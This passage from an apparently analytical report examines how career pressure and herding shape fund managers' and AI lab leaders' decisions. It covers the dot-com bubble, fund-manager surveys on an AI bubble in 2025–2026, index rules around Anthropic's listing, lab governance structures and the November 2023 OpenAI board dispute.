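The analysts in Chen and Jiang's data exaggerated most when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus, perhaps because employers rewarded optimism. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage, but that optimistic ones also did better than their accuracy justified. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their own employer was helping to sell. The same shift happened across the profession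 during the stock-market mania of the late 1990s. In those years, an analyst who doubted the boom risked both standing out from her colleagues and hurting her employer's business. An employer's interest in making sales can therefore push people to go against their own judgment even when they aren't being compared with their peers.

### Followers and gamblers

If managers give up good judgment to conform, funds that conform should do worse. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, measured how strongly each American mutual fund tended to follow the recent trades of other institutions. Funds that followed returned over 2 per cent a year less than funds that went the other way. The gap was wider among managers with stronger career concerns.

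But this gap may mostly reflect a difference in ability. The funds that went against the crowd also did better in shares that institutions hardly traded, where there was no crowd to go against. A manager with no special insight who follows others isn't acting against her own judgment, and her clients might lose even more if she relied on it. The wider gap among managers who had careers to worry about is better evidence that some go against their own views, because the theory predicts that able managers with such worries will hide what they know.

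Experiments can hold ability and information fixed. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, had 657 finance professionals make investment decisions and showed some of them how they ranked against the others. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see the ranking, even when their rank had no effect on their pay. Among 432 students who did the same task, those who were behind took more risk only when their rank affected their pay.

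Comparison with peers therefore changed what professionals did with the same facts, which studies of real portfolios can never quite establish. They did not all react alike, and those who had fallen behind gambled to catch up. In a boom, the wish to match peers and the wish to overtake them can both lead a sceptic who has trailed for two years to buy technology shares, either as many as her peers hold or more.

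### Sceptics in the technology bubble

The Nasdaq index, which contains many of America's technology companies, more than tripled between October 1998 and March 2000. By October 2002 it had lost over three quarters of its value. Many professionals called prices absurd while the index was still rising, and a few acted on that view.

Tony Dye ran investment at Phillips & Drew, a London firm that managed pension money. He argued from the mid-1990s that shares were too expensive, and he kept an unusually large part of his clients' money in cash. His funds sank towards the bottom of the performance tables, and clients moved their money elsewhere. He left the firm at the start of March 2000, days before the Nasdaq peaked.

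Julian Robertson ran Tiger Management, once one of the world's largest hedge funds. He refused to buy technology shares at 1999 prices, and his investors withdrew more than $7 billion in about a year and a half. At the end of March 2000 he announced that he was closing the funds, and wrote that he saw no point in risking investors' money in a market he did not understand. Technology wasn't his only problem, since Tiger had also lost billions betting against the Japanese yen in 1998 and owned a large stake in an airline that did badly.

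People remember both men because the crash came so soon after they left. A pension trustee in 1997 had no way of knowing whether Dye was farsighted or stubborn, and most managers who trail the index for years have not spotted a bubble. The clients' impatience was often reasonable, but sceptical managers still suffered heavily for it. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options*, a study of American mutual funds, suggests that new managers prefer investments that pay off quickly, since these show their skill sooner. A bet against a boom pays off slowly, so a manager who makes one must wait longer to show skill.

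The cases of Dye and Robertson show what could happen to a sceptic who stayed out, but not how many others bought technology shares for fear of the same outcome. Dass, Massa and Patgiri (2008) came closer to showing this in *Mutual Funds and Bubbles* by comparing the contracts under which companies managed mutual funds. Funds whose contracts gave the company a stronger financial incentive to perform well held less in the bubble shares.

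This is some of the best evidence for the first explanation from those years. Two managers with different contracts saw the same news and prices, so there is no obvious reason for them to have held different opinions of Cisco. If both had some doubts, and one had more to gain from acting on them, that would explain why their holdings differed. The evidence would be stronger if the contracts had been assigned at random, because a company that trusts its managers to make independent decisions may also be the kind that offers strong incentives.

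The evidence on younger managers suggests a different conclusion. Greenwood and Nagel's *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009) found that around the peak of the technology bubble, younger managers held more technology shares than older managers did, relative to the benchmarks for their type of fund. Unlike older managers, they bought more after prices rose and cut back after prices fell. Investors also put large amounts of money into the younger managers' funds, which increased the effect of their enthusiasm.

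A few years earlier, Chevalier and Ellison had found that young managers stuck close to their peers. If young managers had still been playing safe in 1999, they would have held about as much technology stock as everyone else. They held far more, so they risked doing worse than their peers if prices fell. They seem more likely to have believed in the boom, having never lived through a crash as professionals. In this they resemble the mortgage specialists who had little or no doubt when they bought houses for themselves in 2005.

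### Riding a bubble is different from conforming

Some investors thought technology shares were overpriced but bought them anyway because they expected to make money. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers between 1998 and 2000. The funds held a larger share of their portfolios in expensive technology companies than the market as a whole did, although economists had often assumed that such investors would bet against a bubble and help deflate it. Relative to the market, their technology holdings peaked in September 1999, about six months before prices did. They also tended to cut their holdings in individual companies before those shares fell, so they gained from much of the rise and avoided much of the fall.

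Clara, a hypothetical hedge fund manager, is sure that a technology share is priced at twice what it is worth. She also thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of rising by another 20 per cent this quarter and a 30 per cent chance of falling by 40 per cent, so on average she expects to gain 2 per cent (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40). She can hold the share without contradicting herself, because her decision depends on where she thinks the price will go this quarter, not on what she thinks the company is worth.

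Then the odds worsen to 60 and 40. Clara now expects to lose 4 per cent on average, so she sells. Daniel, a pension fund manager with the same opinions, keeps his shares because his clients compare him with other funds that still own them. Before the odds changed, nobody could have told the two apart by their holdings. Daniel goes against his own risk judgment only once he expects to lose money and keeps the shares anyway.

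The timing of sales is therefore better evidence of motive than the size of a holding, because someone riding a bubble tries to sell before the crowd, while someone conforming is content to sell with it. Brunnermeier and Nagel's hedge funds mostly resemble Clara. That isn't surprising, because hedge fund managers usually take a share of the profits and often have their own savings in the fund, and their clients are less likely to judge them against an index.

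Fund managers seldom have a single motive. Robertson's investors left because he stayed out of technology, so a hedge fund manager who bought in could have been both chasing profit and protecting his business. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the Quantum Fund for George Soros, bet against internet shares in early 1999 and lost heavily. He switched to buying technology shares later that year and finished it with a large gain. He still held many of them when prices collapsed in the spring of 2000, and he resigned. He said afterwards that he had thought the boom would last a little longer. It is hard to tell from his trades whether he had changed his mind about technology, was trying to profit from the boom while it lasted, or couldn't bear to watch others get rich.

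Riding a bubble can do as much damage as conforming. Clara's purchases help push the price further from what the share is worth, and whoever buys from her at the top takes the loss she avoided. But the remedy would be different, because easing the pressure on managers to match their peers would free Daniel to sell without changing what Clara does. She is already doing what she thinks best for herself and her clients.

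### What carries over to AI labs

Lab leaders differ from fund managers in ways that make some of these findings more relevant to AI and others less so.

Labs can copy their rivals more easily than fund managers can. Fund managers seldom know what their rivals bought last week, which is one reason to doubt that they copy each other's trades. Labs announce their models, and customers can try them the same day. Labs also have little reliable information about what an investment will be worth, and herding among investors was strongest under those conditions. The low scores that Lakonishok and colleagues found for large companies' shares are therefore weak evidence about whether labs copy each other.

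The findings on dismissal apply better to people who invest in AI for clients than to leaders of AI labs. Clients see a fund's results every quarter and can compare them with those of hundreds of funds that invest in the same things, so a 35-year-old manager can lose her job over one bad year in an unusual portfolio. Lab leaders are harder to judge this way because there are only a few frontier labs, the labs don't all sell the same products, and a decision about research may take years to prove right or wrong. Their fame also gives them more room to differ from their peers.

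The small number of labs also limits what anyone can prove. Chevalier and Ellison needed 1,320 yearly records of fund managers to detect a penalty of a few percentage points for being different. Five labs would take 264 years to produce that many. A pressure of that size could exist in AI without showing up in the statistics, so evidence about the labs will have to come mostly from documents, testimony and particular decisions.

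The comparison with riding a bubble applies only to financial risk, and only to people who can get out. A fund can sell its technology shares in days. A company with a half-built data centre can't get out that quickly, and it still has to pay for the work if its share price falls a year later. On safety risk, a leader who plans to race now and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous is making a bet like Clara's. The leader has to recognise the last safe moment and be able to stop when it comes. Druckenmiller, one of the most successful investors of his generation, misjudged the timing in a market whose prices he could check every second.

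When fund managers lose money, it is also mostly money that clients entrusted to them. Daniel's clients could see roughly what he did with their savings and could withdraw the rest if they disliked it, which is more than most people harmed by an AI system could do.

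## Do investors in AI act on their doubts about AI spending?

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month about their market views and their holdings, so their doubts about AI can be compared with how they invest. *AI fears fail to dent fund manager optimism* (Baxter, 2025) reports that in October 2025, 54 per cent of the panel said AI stocks were in a bubble and 38 per cent disagreed. In September, 41 per cent had said so and 48 per cent had disagreed. Yet in October the panel's allocation to shares was at an eight-month high, and it held only 3.8 per cent of its money in cash.

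Doubt and optimism coexisted for most of the following year. The table draws on *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears* (Lichtenberg, 2025) for November 2025 and *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) for February 2026. The October 2026 figures come from *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The main source for November 2026 is *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026).

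| Survey | Doubts about AI | Positions and mood | Cash, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 54% say AI stocks are in a bubble | Allocation to shares at an eight-month high | 3.8 |
| November 2025 | 53% say AI stocks are in a bubble | Most optimistic since February 2025 | 3.7 |
| February 2026 | Record number say companies overinvest | Most optimistic since June 2021, but moving out of technology | 3.4 |
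| October 2026 | 45% expect an AI bubble in 2027, 42% don't | Net 37% overweight in technology, the highest since August 2020 | 3.9 |
| November 2026 | Record 38% say companies overinvest | Net 12% overweight in technology | 3.6 |

### What "net overweight" measures

A net overweight of 37 per cent means that the percentage of respondents who hold more technology than their benchmark does is 37 points higher than the percentage who hold less. For example, 47 per cent might be overweight, 10 per cent underweight and 43 per cent in line with the benchmark. The figure doesn't measure the size of their holdings, so a manager who is one point over the benchmark counts as much as one who has put the whole fund into chip stocks.

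The totals can't show that the same managers held both views. With that invented split, the 45 per cent who expected a bubble could all have been among the 47 per cent who were overweight, or all among the 53 per cent who weren't. A breakdown of the doubters' own holdings would settle the matter.

Any managers who held both views may have had good reasons. The 2025 question was whether AI stocks were already in a bubble, while the 2026 question was whether there would be one in 2027. Someone who thinks a bubble is still to come probably expects prices to rise first, which is a reason to own technology shares now.

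"Technology" also covers more than the companies people worry about. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) found bubble-like pricing among private model developers, speculative data-centre projects and AI application companies with thin profits. They thought revenue and high margins supported the prices of the largest listed infrastructure companies much better. A manager who agreed could call AI a bubble and still buy Nvidia.

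Managers who only want to protect their jobs can match the benchmark and have no need to exceed it, so the October figure counts against benchmark-hugging as the main reason for their enthusiasm. It doesn't rule out peer pressure. A manager whose competitors are all overweight may feel she has to be overweight too, and one who has fallen behind may be gambling to catch up.

Some professionals say they feel this pressure. CFA UK's *Learnings from the CFA Investment Roundtable* (2026) reports a discussion held in June, when the ten largest companies made up about 40 per cent of the S&P 500 index. One speaker said active managers had to choose between following the benchmark and taking "career risk". Another saw "a real deep fear of missing out" among both investors and AI companies. CFA UK didn't name the speakers, which probably made them franker, but they were describing their profession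 in general, and none admitted that they themselves owned investments they didn't believe in.

### The turn in November 2026

Between October and November the net overweight fell by 25 points, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. Only 161 investors answered in October and 169 in November. If these had been separate random samples, chance alone could easily have produced a change of up to about 15 points. The November fall was therefore probably real, but October's rise from 30 to a six-year high of 37 might not have been.

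Falling share prices can't explain the drop unless managers also traded. Suppose a manager has 40 per cent of her fund in technology and her benchmark has 35 per cent. If technology shares fall by 10 per cent, other prices stay the same and she does nothing, her fund will have 37.5 per cent in technology and the benchmark 32.6 per cent. She will still be almost five points above the benchmark.

Managers may have acted on their doubts once the facts changed. John reports that investors feared a slowdown in data-centre spending after the American midterm elections. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that 52 per cent of respondents in *Bank of America* (2026) expected at least one of the biggest technology companies to cut its capital expenditure within six months, up from 30 per cent in October. The share who named an AI bubble as the main risk to markets rose from 23 to 34 per cent.

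The complaint that companies were overinvesting was already a year old by then, but the expectation of an imminent cut was much newer. Managers seem to have sold when they thought trouble was close. Clara, the hypothetical hedge fund manager, did the same without going against her own judgment.

The other reading is that managers followed each other out of the boom, as they had followed each other in. A manager who had doubted the boom all along but was afraid to sell alone could sell safely once prices were falling and her peers had begun to sell. If asked, she too would mention the coming spending cuts, so the survey totals fit her as well as they fit Clara.

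The order in which people sold would help to tell the two explanations apart, because if managers are herding, those with secure careers or their own money at stake should sell first. Goldman Sachs figures cited by 金融界 hint at this. In early October, while the survey's respondents were still adding to their technology holdings, hedge funds were selling more technology than any other sector. But the same hedge funds had raised the seven largest technology companies from 14 per cent of their American share exposure in June to a record 22 per cent, so they had concentrated their technology holdings in fewer companies more than they had left the sector.

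Managers had also moved out of technology in February, and some well-known global funds had cut their holdings of the biggest technology companies because of AI spending. By October the panel was more overweight than at any time in six years. These managers look more like people who kept changing their minds, as the hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin did in public that year, than people who hid a steady doubt all year.

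Fund managers were still overweight in technology in November, and their cash holdings fell from 3.9 per cent to 3.6 per cent, which the bank called "uber-low", according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). With so much of the American market in a few AI-linked companies, a manager who expected a crash would have wanted more cash, but may not have been free to hold it. Clients hire managers to invest in shares, and can keep cash in the bank themselves. In the 1990s, clients left Tony Dye when he held too much cash.

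### Executives who expect to overspend

The executives who order the spending have voiced the same doubts for years. In July 2024 Zuckerberg said there was "a meaningful chance that a lot of the companies are overbuilding now", NBC DFW reported. The same week, Pichai told investors that underinvesting was the greater risk, and that the equipment would be widely useful to Alphabet even if it had bought too much.

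In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta builds as though it will take five, Meta will be out of position for what he considers the most important technology in history. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) adds that he didn't think Meta's survival depended on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money from investors. If Meta could survive wasting $200 billion, it has less to fear from overbuilding than they do. Both chief executives gave their reasons openly and then acted on them, so it is hard to say that either went against his own financial judgment.

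Sequoia venture investor David Cahn took their 2024 remarks as support for his view that "game theory and FOMO" (fear of missing out), not revenue, were driving the spending. This is the second explanation applied to spending, since each company builds because it expects the others to.

Recent share prices offer some evidence against another possible explanation, that shareholders push executives to spend. If they did, a company's shares should rise when it announces more spending. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its forecast for the year's capital expenditure to as much as $205 billion and reported negative free cash flow (the cash left after investment) for the first time since it went public. Its shares fell 7 per cent that week, although its cloud revenue had grown by 82 per cent. Shares in Apple, which has avoided large AI outlays, rose 15 per cent that month. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ $724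 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* quotes Jason Lemire, an investment manager, as saying of such spending that "now it is the less the better".

In a Bank of America survey in November, 42 per cent of fund managers wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets and 33 per cent wanted them to return money to shareholders. Only 16 per cent wanted more capital expenditure, the lowest share since May 2020.

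Executives kept spending despite investors' doubts. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly double the figure a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Zuckerberg's control of the company's votes makes it easier for him to ignore unhappy shareholders, but Pichai, who lacks such control, raised his forecast too.

Shareholder pressure may still have helped start the build-out. Lemire also said that investors used to prefer more spending, and companies made many of their commitments in those years. One week's share price is also weak evidence, because Alphabet's investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once. The shares might have dropped further if Alphabet had fallen behind in AI, but nobody can observe that. Apple is the nearest comparison, but it is a poor guide for Alphabet because it mainly sells devices and can use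 other companies' models. Even so, fear of rivals and the executives' own beliefs explain the 2026 spending better than shareholders' demands do.

### Investors who own shares in rival labs

Before an AI lab goes public, its money comes from venture firms, large technology companies and other private investors, some of which back several competitors. By 2024, both Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI. In November 2025, Microsoft, long OpenAI's most important backer, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

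Investors in AI can have serious doubts and still invest. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into each of three rival labs. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the whole industry is a bubble and all three stakes will become worthless. Otherwise, one lab will return ten times the fund's stake and the other two will return nothing. The fund's expected payout is 0.4 × $1 billion, or $400 million, on an investment of $300 million. When they invest, its partners could truthfully tell an interviewer that AI is probably a bubble.

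Owning several labs ought to give an investor a financial reason to want a slower race between them, whatever she thinks about safety. When one lab takes customers from another, she gains on one holding what she loses on the other, but an accident that ruined the industry would hurt all her holdings. In Gan's model, competition for the commercial prize caused most of the rush, and an investor with equal stakes in all three labs collects the prize whichever lab wins.

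Venture investors have limited influence over AI labs in practice. They usually hold minority stakes, and competition law restricts how far they can coordinate rival companies. They also have to return money to their own clients, normally within about ten years, so delay hurts their returns. Outsiders seldom learn what these investors tell labs in private, so it is hard to know whether any has urged a lab to slow down.

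The prices investors pay for shares in AI labs are weak evidence of how many other investors had doubts. An investor who thinks a listed company is overpriced can bet against its shares, but one who thinks an unlisted lab is overpriced can usually only decline to buy. Wang and Chen cite models from the 1970s in which optimists set the price when pessimists can't act on their views. A lab could therefore reach a very high valuation even if most of the investors it approached declined to invest.

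### When index funds have to buy

Once a lab is listed on a stock exchange, some buyers of its shares make no judgment about it. A fund that tracks an index has to buy whatever enters the index, and the firm that runs the index decides when to add a company.

Several index companies loosened their rules in 2026, shortly before a run of very large listings. Under Nasdaq's new rules, a newly listed company that ranks among the 40 largest in the Nasdaq-100 can join the index after 15 trading days, while smaller ones still wait three months (Nasdaq, 2026). Many new companies sell only a small part of their shares to the public at first. Nasdaq therefore caps the value it counts for such a company at three times the value of its publicly traded shares.

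Nasdaq gives the example of a $1 trillion company that has sold 6 per cent of its shares to the public, worth $60 billion. The index would count it as a $180 billion company, which would have given it a weight of about 1 per cent in March 2026. If funds with $600 billion track the index, they would have to buy $6 billion of the company's shares, a tenth of those sold to the public.

S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected similar exceptions for its S&P 500. Before joining, a company must still have traded for 12 months and made a profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. The firm did open its broad-market indexes to large new companies after a few days of trading.

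Nasdaq says it made the change because companies now stay private for longer and are larger and more mature when they list. Parekh points out that exchanges compete for listings and also run indexes, so they can offer quick index entry to attract a company. SpaceX reportedly made quick entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange. Nasdaq's stated reason may be sincere, but it also stood to gain a good deal of business.

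### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Yet in that month's Bank of America survey, which had closed six days earlier, fund managers cut their technology overweight by the most in 20 years. The buyers may not have been the same people as the managers surveyed, and some managers may have sold other technology shares to make room for Anthropic's.

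Index funds will supply some of the demand. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) quotes one estimate that funds tracking all the main indexes could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, and another that they could buy 29 per cent of the shares sold. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Estimates of buying for that index alone range from roughly $6 billion, in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), to more than $12 billion, a JPMorgan figure reported by Parekh. Nasdaq's own arithmetic gives about $11 billion at the offer price, if funds with $800 billion track the index and the index is worth what it was in March.

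Those purchases aren't evidence of anyone's opinion of Anthropic. The active managers who bought in November had more choice. Many American share funds use the S&P 500 as their benchmark, and Anthropic can't enter it before late 2027, so managers of those funds who bought Anthropic shares risked falling behind the index.

Broader indexes have put little pressure on managers so far. In *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), Vanguard expected the shares to start at 0.05 to 0.15 per cent of its total American market fund. A manager who owned none would trail the fund's index by at most 0.15 percentage points if Anthropic's price doubled. Fear of lagging a benchmark therefore explains little of the demand in November. It will matter more as early owners sell their shares, because the larger float will raise the company's weight in the index.

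Some buyers may have wanted the shares only because index funds would need them later. Some traders specialise in buying before the funds do and then selling to them, which they can do even if they think the company is badly overpriced. Anthropic's shares closed below $83 as late as 25 November and reached $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the rise came from these traders, because the likely date of entry into the index had been public since before the listing.

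Better evidence of what investors believe may come from those who owned shares before the listing. On 15 December, restrictions expire on as many as 303 million shares, worth about $37 billion at the 3 December price, and employees and early investors will be free to sell them. This is the closest equivalent so far to the test that Cheng and colleagues ran on mortgage specialists' homes. Heavy selling wouldn't prove that insiders doubt the company, since anyone whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares has good reason to sell some. A fair test would compare their sales with those of employees and early investors at other newly listed companies.

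### The doubters have often been wrong

Investors who ignored their doubts about AI have mostly done well. The technology has improved faster than most people forecast, and sometimes faster than even the heads of the labs forecast. Revenue has also exceeded most forecasts. An investor who sold her shares when the bubble reading hit its record in October 2025 would have seen American indexes close to all-time highs in June 2026.

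Someone who has been wrong several times should become less sure of herself. Suppose Ines is 60 per cent sure that AI is a bubble, and thinks strong quarterly sales are twice as likely if it isn't. After two strong quarters, she should be only 27 per cent sure. If she then buys AI shares, she is following her current judgment, though she might look like a hypocrite to someone who reads an old interview in which she called AI a bubble.

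How much Ines should lower her estimate of the chance of a bubble depends on whose sales she looks at. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's record quarter, when it took $75.2 billion from data centres. But Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' capital expenditure, so it would be strong in a bubble as well. If strong sales at Nvidia are only 1.1 times as likely without a bubble as with one, two record quarters should lower her estimate only from 60 to 55 per cent. Revenue from customers who use AI is better evidence that the spending will pay off. Cahn calculated in 2024 that the industry needed $600 billion of AI revenue a year to justify what it had already spent on chips and data centres, and it has spent far more since then.

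Ines might also be right about the danger and still have no reason to sell. Wang and Chen cite Greenwood and colleagues (2019), who found that an industry whose shares have risen sharply is more likely to crash but doesn't necessarily earn lower returns on average. Gains from booms that continue can offset losses from those that crash. An investor who can bear those losses may sincerely expect a crash to be more likely than usual and still keep her shares.

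## Who can reward or dismiss the leaders of AI labs?

The first explanation applies only if someone can punish a leader for a mistake that peers didn't make. Clients and employers can do that to a fund manager. Lab leaders vary much more in how easily they can be punished. OpenAI's board has already dismissed Sam Altman once, while Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined.

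| Lab and leader | Who can remove the leader | Who controls the votes | How the company pays the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | The company's board | A non-profit foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | A small salary, and no shares in the 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | The board, most of which a trust elects | The seven founders jointly, on most other matters | Salary, plus shares and options that depend on his staying and on the listing |
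| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | Sundar Pichai, whom Alphabet's board can dismiss | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | Unpublished for Hassabis, mostly shares for Pichai |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | The board, whose members he can replace | Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent | $1 a year, on top of the shares he already owns |
| xAI (part of SpaceX), Elon Musk | SpaceX's board, whose members he can replace | Musk | Shares, if SpaceX meets very ambitious targets |

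Only Pichai's pay is known to have depended on how his company did against others. In December 2022 Alphabet gave him a share award, and three fifths of its target value depended on how Alphabet's shares performed against those of the other companies in the S&P 100. The index includes banks and drug makers as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. If an AI boom had lifted their shares while Alphabet stayed out, Pichai would have lost part of his award, even if he had good reasons for staying out.

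SpaceX paid Musk $54,080 in 2025, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, and promised him more shares if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars. A second award depends on data centres in space. His targets aren't tied to rivals. None of the five companies' published terms ties a leader's pay to the safety of its AI.

### Four votes at OpenAI

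OpenAI's investors can't choose its directors. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company. This spring the Foundation's board consisted of Altman and seven independent directors. Seven of these eight people also made up the company's board, so four of the company's directors could dismiss Altman.

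The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months, but only if holders of two thirds of the shares outside the Foundation agree. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft 27 per cent, and staff and other investors 47 per cent. Microsoft therefore held 36 per cent of the shares outside the Foundation, enough to block any removal. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation could immediately choose the replacement, so Fried and Reiter think the power is weak.

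Formally, OpenAI's directors are unusually free to act on doubts about safety. The company's charter forbids them to consider shareholders' profits when they decide safety and security matters. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can also stop a release that the company's own risk limits would allow.

### A trust, seven founders and the staff

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers to a board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove most of the board's members. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so a higher share price shouldn't affect how they judge Amodei. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, by a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like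 a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor.

The founders control most other votes through a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the seven founders decide together how to vote this share, and that if most of them can't agree, it follows the split among public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Until then, people who bought shares in November generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. A fund manager who thinks Amodei is too cautious can sell her shares, but she can't vote him out. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for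 Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites two people who said this was the intention.

Staff also hold a special class of share that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and staff together to overrule the trust. So the trustees could turn against Amodei and still be overruled if his co-founders and employees took his side.

Anthropic's founders get equal pay. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, received grants in 2026 that would be worth about $505 million each if the company were valued at $2 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). The share units in those grants began to pay out only once Anthropic was listed, and continue only while the Amodeis stay. This gave them a reason to go public, but a minor one, since they each already owned about 240 million shares,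 worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board has already tried to use its power. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman. They said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving examples. Sutskever owned equity in OpenAI, but the other three were independent directors, whom the company barred from having any financial interest in it, according to Fried and Reiter. None of the four answered to investors, whom OpenAI had advised to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

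Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit arm, learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital both pressed for his return. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money.

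Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that letting this happen couldn't be consistent with its mission. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, replied that it could be. On the 19th the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, the former chairman Greg Brockman and their colleagues for a new research team. On the 20th, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. On the 22nd the board agreed to bring Altman back, and only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

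Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign believable, because an employee who left could keep working with the same people on much the same research. Without the offer, she would have lost her salary and perhaps her shares.

The 700 people who signed the letter may not all have concluded that the board was wrong. Signing was easy because nobody had to resign that day, and refusing became harder as more colleagues signed. An employee who privately sided with the board may have signed for the same reason Omar copied Ruth. Others may have reasoned that if nearly everyone left, there would soon be no company to stay at.

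### What the directors said later

Musk's lawsuit revealed much more about the board's reasons. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it in a form that would disappear, and didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

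Other witnesses supported parts of this account. Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom for The Verge that Toner said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She also said the reason for the dismissal was a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act.

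It is less clear that the board was acting on a fear of dangerous AI. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. But the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts partly overlap, because a board that can't believe its chief executive can't judge safety either. Still, the dispute was mainly about honesty, so it is an imperfect test of what happens to directors who act on a risk judgment.

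### A lesson about power or a lesson about method

The OpenAI board had full legal authority and no investors to answer to, and only one of the four directors who dismissed Altman had a financial stake in the company. They still lost within five days to people who had no vote. A director at another lab who doubts her chief executive might reasonably decide to keep quiet, since by speaking up she could lose her seat and leave him stronger.

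Fried and Reiter argue that directors who answered to nobody hurt investors and set back their own cause, both at OpenAI and at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to end sales in Israel, the parent company responded by enabling the Israeli licensee to keep selling there permanently. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Murati, who were reportedly among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left and started competing companies.

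The second half of that argument is weaker. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, so he might have left anyway. We also can't know how safe OpenAI would have been under a different chief executive.

The competing reading is that the board had a defensible case and handled it badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he said it hadn't occurred to him to check it with the people it concerned. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the lack of candour. The board also made Murati interim chief executive, and she then signed the letter demanding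 Altman's return.

The board might have won if it had interviewed the witnesses itself, published several documented examples on the first day and lined up a successor whom the staff respected. In November 2023, employees had only one vague sentence from people they hardly knew. They would have had a real decision to make if they had read then what Murati said under oath in 2026.

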